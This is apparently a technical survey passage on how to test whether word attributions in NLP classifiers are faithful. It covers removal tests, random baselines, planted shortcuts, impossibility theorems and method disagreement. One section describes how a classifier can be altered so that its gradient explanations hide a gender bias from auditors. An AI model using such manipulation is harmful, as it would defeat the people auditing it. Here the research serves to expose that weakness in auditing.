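An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it matches what people think the reason should be. An explanation can have either property without the other, so Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to state which one they are measuring. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending and an explanation of that estimate. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe a false account of how the model reached its estimate, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst outcome.

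A faithful explanation can also look wrong to a person. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained classifiers to sort posts from online discussion groups by topic. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in these posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. In one post, LRP marked the surname as evidence for that topic, but the person who listed the post's relevant words did not include it. If the classifier did rely on the name, scoring LRP against the human list would count a correct attribution as an error.

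### What people can't judge

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also reject comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because those answers describe how a model should reason, and an explanation method also has to work when the model is wrong.

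Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions does not test whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show which words the model relied on.

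Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether attributions that agree with human explanations are also more faithful. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide how the two sentences are logically related, and annotators have marked the words that justify the right answer. On three language models, the overlap between an attribution and the marked words had a correlation of less than 0.04 with a measure of faithfulness. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but a strong link is unlikely on this task.

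The definition of faithfulness is still vague, because "what the model computed" could mean the effect of cutting a word, the word's share of the output or something else. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the field has no standard definition and that each test measures some property its designers expect a good explanation to have. They point out that any attribution simplifies the model, so with enough searching one can always find an input where it misleads. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

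### Removing the highest-scoring words

Most of the tests described so far remove words and measure what happens to the prediction. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class and $T_k$ the $k$ words with the highest scores. Two standard measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T_k)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T_k \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the important words should hurt the prediction, and sufficiency should be low because those words alone should be enough to support it. A most-relevant-first curve shows the probability as words are removed one at a time, starting with the highest score. A faster fall in probability indicates a better ranking.

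Suppose a classifier gives the review "a superb, wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability drops to 0.85 if one of the two adjectives is removed and to 0.50 if both are. Removing "a" or "film" makes no difference. Attribution A ranks the words "superb", "wonderful", "film", "a", and attribution B ranks them "superb", "film", "wonderful", "a".

| | Attribution A | Attribution B |
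|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency, top word | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency, top two words | 0 | 0.05 |
| Probability after removing 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | 0.85, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Average of the curve | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Attribution A is better on every measure that covers more than the top word. The two attributions tie when only one word is removed, and a comprehensiveness of 0.05 makes "superb" look unimportant. The sufficiency test shows that it matters, because "superb" alone keeps the probability at 0.85. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, removal tests rely on the assumption that words contribute independently, which is false for these two adjectives.

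The example also shows that a raw score is hard to interpret by itself. The review contains six possible pairs of words. Removing "superb" and "wonderful" lowers the probability by 0.40, removing one adjective and one neutral word lowers it by 0.05, and removing the two neutral words has no effect. The average drop over all six pairs is 0.10. Attribution B's comprehensiveness for two words is 0.05, which is positive but lower than a random choice of two words would score on average.

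### Texts with holes

A more serious objection to removal tests is that they run the model on texts unlike any it was trained on. "A film" is still a normal phrase, but a sufficiency test that keeps a fifth of a 200-word review gives the model 40 disconnected words. As Huang and Chan summarise the objection, the model's response to such fragments may have little to do with how it processed the full sentence.

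Suppose a classifier's probability for "positive" drops to 0.60 whenever a sentence is ungrammatical. Removing "is" from "the acting is superb" then gives a high comprehensiveness score, although "is" carries no sentiment. An attribution that ranked such words first would do well in the test. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms instead of experiments.

One response is to train the model further on damaged texts until it handles them. Basu and Chakraborty object that this changes the model, so the test no longer applies to the one in use. Their method, Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE), leaves the model unchanged.

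### ICE: comparing with random words

ICE keeps the top-scoring 20 per cent of a text's tokens and gets rid of the others in two different ways. One is deletion. The other replaces them with tokens from other texts, leaving out tokens that are known to indicate a label. ICE then computes how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(x) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

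where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random selections of the same size. The share of these that the attribution beats is its win rate. An uninformative attribution should have a win rate of about 50 per cent, and Basu and Chakraborty call one faithful if it exceeds 60.

One example is the text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which has a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. If the attribution selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and deleting the other words leaves a score of 0.72, the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79 of the original text's lead over the empty text. If this score beats those of 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92 per cent. When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the model reads "gorgeous a seductive an", its score is 0.61, and the win rate is only 68 per cent.

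In their experiments, seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights worked on four English datasets, and Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients as attributions. Some win rates depended heavily on the way of removing words:

| Win rate (per cent) | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
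| Llama 3.2 on IMDB reviews, attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention is slightly better than the gradient under deletion and far worse under replacement, so their ranking depends on which test is used. Such a large gap between the tests is unusual. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, but the median difference was only 1.7 points. For attention, changing how words were removed moved the win rate across a threshold of 55 per cent in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

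On the long IMDB reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Basu and Chakraborty suggest this is because deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while replacement at least preserves its length. But replacement also damages the text, since "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more like normal English than "gorgeous seductive". Agreement between deletion and replacement is therefore reassuring, but when they disagree, it's unclear which result to believe. Basu and Chakraborty recommend treating disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

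Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random, with win rates below 50 per cent. Gradients account for 14 of these, often because they gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. But only two of the 18 win rates are below 40 per cent, and several are within two or three points of 50, a difference that chance could produce over 500 texts.

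The win rate also counts ties as losses. In a five-token text with one token to select, a random selection matches the ranking's a fifth of the time, so a meaningless ranking would win only about 40 per cent of comparisons. This matters little for long texts, where two selections are rarely identical.

Basu and Chakraborty's larger comparison shows why some random baseline is necessary. It scored steps in the written reasoning of ten large models instead of single words. Raw comprehensiveness and the win rate led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 combinations, and in 49 of those only the raw score looked good. In one case on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20 per cent of the time. Removing almost any steps would have damaged the output about as much.

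### Keeping the amount of text equal

Most removal tests use only the ranking of the words. A test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 also uses the sizes of the scores, which it assumes are between 0 and 1. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets the embedding to zero, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding in about nine out of ten trials.

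The test compares the model's predicted distribution over next tokens before and after this treatment. Let $\Delta_{\text{kept}}$ be the distance between the two distributions, $\Delta_{\text{removed}}$ the distance when each token instead disappears with a probability equal to its score, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when all embeddings are zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

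Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency and Soft-NC a version of comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this test. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2), and another gives them the squares of these, (0.81, 0.25, 0.16, 0.04). Both methods rank the words identically, but the test keeps 2 words on average for the first and 1.26 for the second. The first method can do better on Soft-NS simply because the model receives more of the text.

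This happened on IMDB reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Ordinary gradient methods kept about 20 words and had a Soft-NS below 0.09. By this measure, random scores would be a better explanation than integrated gradients.

To correct the flaw, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed value $\pi$:

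$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the four-word example with $\pi = 0.5$, the power is 1 for the first method and 1/2 for the second, and the two sets of scores become identical. The test is repeated for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, and the results are combined into one number. The attention weights can also be held at their original values during the test, to separate the effect of losing a word's content from the effect of the model redirecting its attention to other words.

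They used the corrected test to evaluate their own method, Grad-ELLM. In each attention layer, Grad-ELLM multiplies a token's value vector by a weight based on how well the token's key matches the query, then takes the dot product with the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output. For a weight of 0.5, a value vector of (2, 1) and a gradient of (3, −4), the result is 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. Grad-ELLM sets negative results to zero and combines the results from all layers. To get the weights, it rescales the query-key products to between 0 and 1 instead of using the softmax, which would often give nearly all the weight to a few tokens.

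Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models tested, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, but the evidence that it is better than other methods is weak. On one model, it scored 0.520, compared with 0.517 for the next best method and 0.499 for random attributions, which beat gradient × input. On the other, its lead came from a single dataset, BoolQ, whose values above 2 dominate the average. Without BoolQ, plain attention, DeepLIFT and a method that zeroes one token at a time would all have had higher averages than Grad-ELLM.

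On the corrected Soft-NS, every method beat random scores on average, but no method was clearly best. Making the comparison fair removed much of the apparent difference between methods. On the dataset of short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept at least half the text. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the objection to unnatural inputs still applies, because the test sets embeddings to zero.

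### Planted shortcuts

Another way to test attributions is to use a model trained so that we know what it relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes planting a shortcut in the training data. For example, we could add a made-up word, "zorv", to many training reviews and label all of those reviews "positive". After training, we add "zorv" to new negative reviews. If the model now classifies them as positive, it has learned the shortcut, and a faithful attribution should rank "zorv" at or near the top.

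This test addresses the objection about human judgement because the right answer comes from an experiment on the model rather than from anyone's opinion of what matters in a review. Most readers would find an explanation that highlights "zorv" implausible. The test also resembles an important practical use of attributions, alerting developers to shortcuts in their data. That use is hard to evaluate in practice because developers don't know in advance which shortcuts their model has learned.

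*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* compared many configurations of four popular methods. The configurations differed in choices such as how to combine the scores of an embedding's entries into one. Some that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding shortcuts than those it had recommended. But a planted word is an unusually simple target, because a model that depends on "zorv" can ignore nearly everything else in the text. A method that finds the planted word may still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph.

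### Joined documents

Poerner and colleagues tested attribution methods against known answers without changing the model. They shuffled the sentences of their test documents and joined them, ten at a time, into new documents. If the model classifies one of these as "electronics", the evidence most likely comes from a sentence taken from an electronics post. An attribution method gets a point if the word it scores highest is in a sentence from an electronics post.

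The test covered five types of network, all older than transformers. With 20 discussion topics, a randomly chosen word earned a point about 20 per cent of the time. LRP earned one in 79 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the network. The gradient norm scored 79 per cent on a convolutional network, but only 25 to 47 per cent on the other four. On restaurant and business reviews, which have two classes, random words scored 66 to 70 per cent, and the gradient norm did no better than random words on most of the networks.

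Each sentence in a joined document is intact, which avoids the worst of the problem with removal. The document as a whole is still incoherent, and the answer key contains errors, because a positive review can include a negative sentence. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously but consider comparisons between methods valid.

LIMSSE, the researchers' own variant of LIME, mostly did best in this test. It runs the model on thousands of short excerpts of up to six words and fits a linear model to the results. But it did badly when the same researchers tested whether methods could find a verb's subject. It picked the subject in 62 to 67 per cent of correctly predicted sentences, no better than a rule that always picks the word just before the verb. LRP picked it in 86 to 91 per cent. A subject can be far from its verb, and six-word excerpts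 can't show a connection over a longer distance. A method's success on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* used the same kind of test to compare ALTI-Logit with LRP on transformers. A parser identified the subject of each verb in sentences from Wikipedia, and only sentences where the model chose the correct verb form counted. The earlier table of results used the subject's rank, while this one shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

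| Per cent of sentences | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The plain gradient norm ties with AttnLRP on BERT but is barely better than random on Llama. Gradient × input is slightly worse than random on GPT-2. On the older recurrent networks that Poerner and colleagues tested, gradient × input found the subject more often than the gradient norm did, but on BERT and GPT-2 the gradient norm does better. Normalisation may explain the reversal, since Ali and colleagues showed that it destroys most of the total that gradient × input should divide among the words.

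The result of a test also depends on the measure used. *A Close Look* tried a measure under which the subject should score above zero and every other word should score zero or below. Random scores get about 50 per cent on this measure, and both versions of LRP do worse on all six models in the study. The requirement is unreasonable, because words such as "that" or "in" can legitimately contribute a little to the choice of verb form.

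A small error in the answer key can change the results a lot. An earlier version of the test, by Ferrando and colleagues, used the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, but in a sentence with several clauses that subject may belong to another verb. ALTI-Logit's rank-based score on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with that key and 0.81 with the corrected one.

A correct parse doesn't show which words the model used to predict the verb's number. Poerner and colleagues point out that in "few if any events in history are", "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural. In "the dogs that bark are", the model could rely on "bark", which is already plural. An attribution that gave most of the credit to "bark" might be faithful and still fail a test that expects the subject, "dogs", to get the most credit.

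Jacovi and Goldberg see this problem in all answer keys based on what a model should do. To reduce it here, we could switch only the subject of each sentence between singular and plural, and keep the sentences where the model's choice of verb switches too.

Answer keys have been criticised for leaving out a network's mistakes, so Poerner and colleagues also scored attributions for wrong predictions. When a network chose the wrong verb form, a method earned a point if its top-ranked word was a noun that matched the predicted form, singular or plural. For example, a model that wrongly predicts a plural verb after "the link provided by the editors" probably does so because of "editors". LRP scored 52 to 63 per cent on such errors, compared with about 12 per cent for words chosen at random.

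### Comparing with an untrained network

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the text, by replacing its trained weights with random ones. If a method still produces the same scores, they can't depend on anything the model learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that maps of important pixels can still look sensible after this replacement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes this finding in a wider set of failures.

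The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance results. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks also need to be tested on a network known to contain nothing worth explaining.

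A method that scored words by how rare they are would fail this test because it would give the same scores for every network, trained or not. Its scores would still look plausible, since it would highlight "superb" and ignore "the" in almost any review. Multiplying each weight by its input in a linear model would pass, since changing the weights changes the scores.

The comparison can also provide a significance test. We choose a measure of success, such as how often the subject is among the top two tokens, and compute it for the trained network and for $B$ copies with random weights. If $b$ of the copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

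$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test doesn't require training any new networks, so it is practical for large models too.

A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, though, because different words produce different vectors. *The Dead Salmons* ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and trained a simple classifier on the resulting vectors. The classifier predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. So a researcher who finds sentiment in a trained model's vectors has to show that there is more of it than in a random model's. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests less drastic controls, such as randomising a single block or using a half-trained version of the model, to find out which part of the training a result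 depends on.

This experiment concerned a classifier trained on internal vectors, not word scores, so it doesn't show how individual attribution methods for text would perform. Passing the test is also only a minimal requirement, as *The Dead Salmons* says of such corrections in general. In the gate example, one rule gives all the credit to the first input, (6, 0), and another gives it all to the second, (0, 6). If the two inputs came from earlier layers of a network, randomising those layers would change both sets of scores, so both rules would pass though they assign credit in opposite ways.

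## Why methods disagree, and what no attribution can guarantee

The tests of faithfulness don't single out one best method, and methods that do reasonably well on them can still rank the words of the same text very differently. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured these differences on the transformer DistilBERT and on a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. These are the averages for two sets of film reviews:

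| Kendall's τ | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
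| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate SHAP by building on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively, which explains the high values in the first two rows. *Order in the Court*, an earlier version of the study, leaves out such related pairs. Across five datasets, the average τ between the remaining methods, excluding attention, was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put only about 55 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

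These numbers make the disagreement look worse than it would to a reader of heat maps. Suppose two methods agree on the most important word in a 20-word sentence and rank the other 19 at random. Only 19 of the 190 word pairs include the top word, so τ is about 0.10 on average. Neely and colleagues show a film review for which nearly all the methods highlight "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01. But *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found considerable disagreement even when comparing only the top-scoring features. Its results suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity.

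Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by how well it correlates with other methods. If the other methods don't agree with each other, none of them can serve as the standard. This argument weakens part of the original case against attention, but not the comparison with leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing a word whether or not other methods agree with it.

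### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement would remain even if every calculation were exact, because the methods measure different things. In the redundancy example, their scores differ, but each is correct for what its method measures.

Poor approximation also causes disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate SHAP values, so they should agree if both are accurate. On DistilBERT, their τ was between 0.04 and 0.18 on all five datasets, so at least one is a poor estimate there. Part of the reason may be that Deep-SHAP inherits DeepLIFT's difficulty with the products in attention.

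Scores can also reflect the method more than the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training classifiers on data with nothing to learn. One dataset consisted of random sequences of 20 full stops and commas, with a random label for each sequence. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, and none did better than chance on new sequences. They then recorded which of the 20 positions scored highest under each of six methods. No position carried any information about the label, so they expected each to score highest about equally often.

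On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. Kamp and colleagues measured such preferences as a distance from an even distribution, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. The gradient scored 0.66, and the other five methods scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of three artificial datasets and two models. Integrated gradients was more even across positions on the same ModernBERT classifiers, but it favoured full stops over commas.

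The gradient's preference for the first token varies with the model and the input, however. In BERT, the methods' preferences were mostly for positions towards the end of the sequence. On ModernBERT, when the sequences contained only different punctuation marks, the gradient's position preference dropped to 0.05, but its preference for particular marks was by far the strongest.

Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods must introduce some of this bias, because a bias that came only from the model would show up in every method. But methods that measure different things can respond differently to the same quirk of a model. A network that has learned nothing useful may still be slightly more sensitive to its first token, and a gradient that showed this would be accurate. The sensitivity would have to be tiny, because in the dataset where they checked, removing the top-scoring token changed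 the probability by no more than about 0.01 on average. A ranking doesn't show how small the effect is, because it always puts some word first, even when no word matters.

They also tested natural text, using three-sentence passages in which either all the sentences described causes and effects or none did. Each passage appeared in all six possible orders, so the strongest evidence came equally often in each position. Both models classified almost every passage correctly. With BERT, the top-scoring word fell slightly too often in the last sentence, while with ModernBERT it was spread more evenly overall. The plain gradient was no longer the outlier among the methods. These results justify checking a particular model for position effects, but not applying a general correction to gradient scores.

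In all six combinations on the artificial data, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the others also had the strongest position preference. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be unreliable. But the pattern partly results from the comparison itself. If most methods have little position preference, the one that differs most from them will usually have the strongest preference.

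### Scores that a developer can redirect

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can deliberately mislead readers by altering a BERT classifier so that its gradient scores highlight harmless words while its predictions barely change. The altered models gave the same predictions as the originals for 99 per cent of film reviews and 98 per cent of sentence pairs. But gradient × input ranked the first word highest in more than 98 per cent of the texts, compared with less than 9 per cent before the change.

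This is possible because functions with nearly equal values can have very different gradients. The altered model's gradients are still correct derivatives, so checking the calculation would not expose the change. Integrated gradients was the most resistant of the three methods tested and often gave almost the same scores as before. But its implementation invariance applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function. In one variant of the experiment, its attributions for the altered model were misleading on about half the reviews.

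Wang and colleagues also built a strongly gender-biased classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians, and showed that the altered scores could conceal the bias. The risk is greatest when an outside auditor gets the model from someone who wants it to pass. A removal test would probably reveal that the scores don't match the model's behavior, because deleting the harmless words they highlight would hardly change the predictions.

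### When the same score fits opposite behaviours

Honest, exactly computed scores can mislead too. Suppose a user sees an input's score and wants to know whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. Their theorem has three premises:

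- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour of the output near the actual input, the class includes models that behave that way there and follow any simple piecewise linear course elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.
- The attribution method is complete and linear, like integrated gradients and SHAP.
- The user wants to know how the output changes as one input varies within some range around its actual value, and has only the scores to go on. The baseline lies outside that range.

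Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the lowest probability, over all models in the class whose output rises, that the user correctly answers "rises". Let $p_{\text{fall}}$ be the same for models whose output falls. However the user interprets the scores, the theorem says that

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \leq 1$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so both reach this limit without looking at any scores. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays the same".

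Two functions of one input are enough to show the idea of the proof. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| | $f(x) = x/2$ | $f(x) = \min(x, 3 - x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Score from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of raising $x$ from 2 to 2.1 | +0.05 | −0.1 |

With only one input, completeness gives that input the whole difference from the baseline, so both functions get a score of 1. If a user who sees a score of 1 answers "rises" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for the first function and $1 - p$ for the second, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The general proof likewise fixes the function's behaviour near the input, then chooses its values further away to produce any desired score. If the model has other inputs that don't affect the output, linearity ensures that they don't change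 the score.

The redundancy example has the same problem. At (2, 1), integrated gradients gives the two words scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The function $(x_1 + x_2)/3$ has the same scores there, and the same outputs at (2, 1) and at the baseline. Removing the first word lowers this function's output by 2/3, and halving the word's strength lowers it by 1/3, but in the redundancy example both changes leave the output at 1. Someone who knows only the scores can't tell the two functions apart.

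### How much the premises exclude

The premise about rich models is the easiest to question, because training produces only some of the networks in a class. If trained networks rarely behaved like the second function in the table, the scores could be useful in practice without a guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope 25 to 50 per cent of the time.

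They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict if the output would rise or fall when an input changed, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments, none of which involved text. The results may not carry over to all text classifiers, because some are nearly linear, and for an exactly linear model the scores do answer such questions.

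The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete and linear, but these can also be unreliable. The gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, while Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods don't guarantee even this. For larger changes the gradient can fail too, as it does beyond the cap in the redundancy example. In the experiments, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images.

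The premise about the user's question fits text less well. Readers usually want to know what would happen without a word, and removing it moves its input to the baseline, outside the range the theorem covers. If the output depended on only one word, a complete score would exactly equal the effect of removing that word. This no longer holds once words interact, as the redundancy example shows without the theorem. The theorem also doesn't affect someone who only wants to divide the output among the words, because that question isn't about how the output would change.

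### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. Suppose the task is to find out whether an input matters within a range $\delta$, where a change in output counts if it is larger than $\varepsilon$. The user tries $n$ random changes and concludes that the input matters if any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This test never raises a false alarm. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, the test detects an input that matters with a probability of at least

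$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough to give a probability of 92 per cent. The number of queries rises steeply if several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a probability above 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 queries.

For text, a user could check whether any of 50 replacement words would change a review's classification, which takes 50 forward passes. The question has to be narrow because testing every combination of words would take far too many passes. Direct queries also largely avoid the objection that removal tests use unnatural texts. If the user wants to know how the model classifies an edited text, the model's output for that text is the answer, even if the text is odd.

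### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A different impossibility result concerns models that someone trains more than once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, show that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. They use these words in unusual senses:

- Faithful means that the ranking follows the model's attribution scores. It doesn't mean that the scores reflect what the model computed.
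- Stable means that the ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- Complete means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. It has nothing to do with whether the scores add up to the output.

Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" always occur together in the training reviews. One training run might give them weights of 2 and 1, and another might give them 1 and 2. Both models add 3 to the score of any review that contains both words, so they do equally well on such data. But a faithful ranking puts "superb" first for one model and "wonderful" first for the other. A stable ranking must have the same order for both models, so it will be unfaithful to one of them.

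This is essentially the whole proof. It assumes that for any two correlated features, some versions of the model rank one higher and some the other. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the result's importance depends on how often the assumption is true. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever training involves chance and treats the two features symmetrically, though they acknowledge that one step of their argument is informal.

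Their evidence comes mostly from tables of data. They trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 datasets and looked for correlated pairs of features whose order of importance differed in more than 10 per cent of the models. They found at least one such pair in 68 per cent of the datasets. One pair was enough for a dataset to count, so datasets with many features qualified easily. Correlated features do not always change order. Three correlated pairs in a set of real loan records kept the same order because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

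The practical consequences can still be serious. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, Caraker and colleagues compared the main reason for each refusal across 25 retrained models. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the reason varied with the model. The evidence for text is weaker. When they trained DistilBERT on film reviews five times and ranked words by attention, 14.5 per cent of neighbouring pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". They call this result preliminary.

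The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. This helps a researcher who wants to know which features matter for a task in general, but not an applicant who wants to know why one particular model refused a loan, since the other 24 models played no part in that decision. The applicant doesn't need a ranking that stays the same across models, so the impossibility result doesn't apply.

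### How people read highlighted words

Even a correct score can mislead readers. In a user study published in 2023, Jacovi and colleagues found that neighbouring words affect how people interpret highlighted ones. Kamp and colleagues describe the study as showing that people's judgements of importance depend on which words are highlighted and where they are. A method that favours certain positions or words could therefore distort a reader's impression further. Readers also can't tell from a heat map whether the model relies on a highlighted "the" or the method scored it too highly.

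Researchers also misread scores. A score near zero doesn't show that an input has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of the entry criteria for cancer trials that took SHAP values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. For example, the function $|x - 1|$ outputs 1 both at an input of 2 and at a baseline of 0, so any complete method gives the input a score of zero. Yet raising the input from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.1. The study's conclusion may still be right, but only a direct test of each criterion would show it.

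Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the case at hand, possibly alongside other tests. Asking people tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. A heat map of a biography that leaves "she" unmarked would probably reassure most readers, but Wang and colleagues showed that a biased classifier can produce such a map.

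## Training a model to rely on the right words

If attributions show that a model relies on the wrong words, a developer can try to correct it during training. Explanation regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's attributions depart from a pattern that people have chosen. The argument for it has four premises:

- Labels leave open which words a model uses.
- People know which words ought to matter.
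- Penalising the wrong attributions changes which words the model uses.
- A model that uses the right words predicts better on new data.

There is good evidence for the premise about labels. The other three hold in some experiments and fail in others.

### One training example

The combined loss is the usual prediction error plus a weighted penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in C} (\phi_i - t_i)^2$$

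Here $y$ is the correct label, $C$ is the set of words for which someone has chosen a target, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $i$, $t_i$ is its target, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

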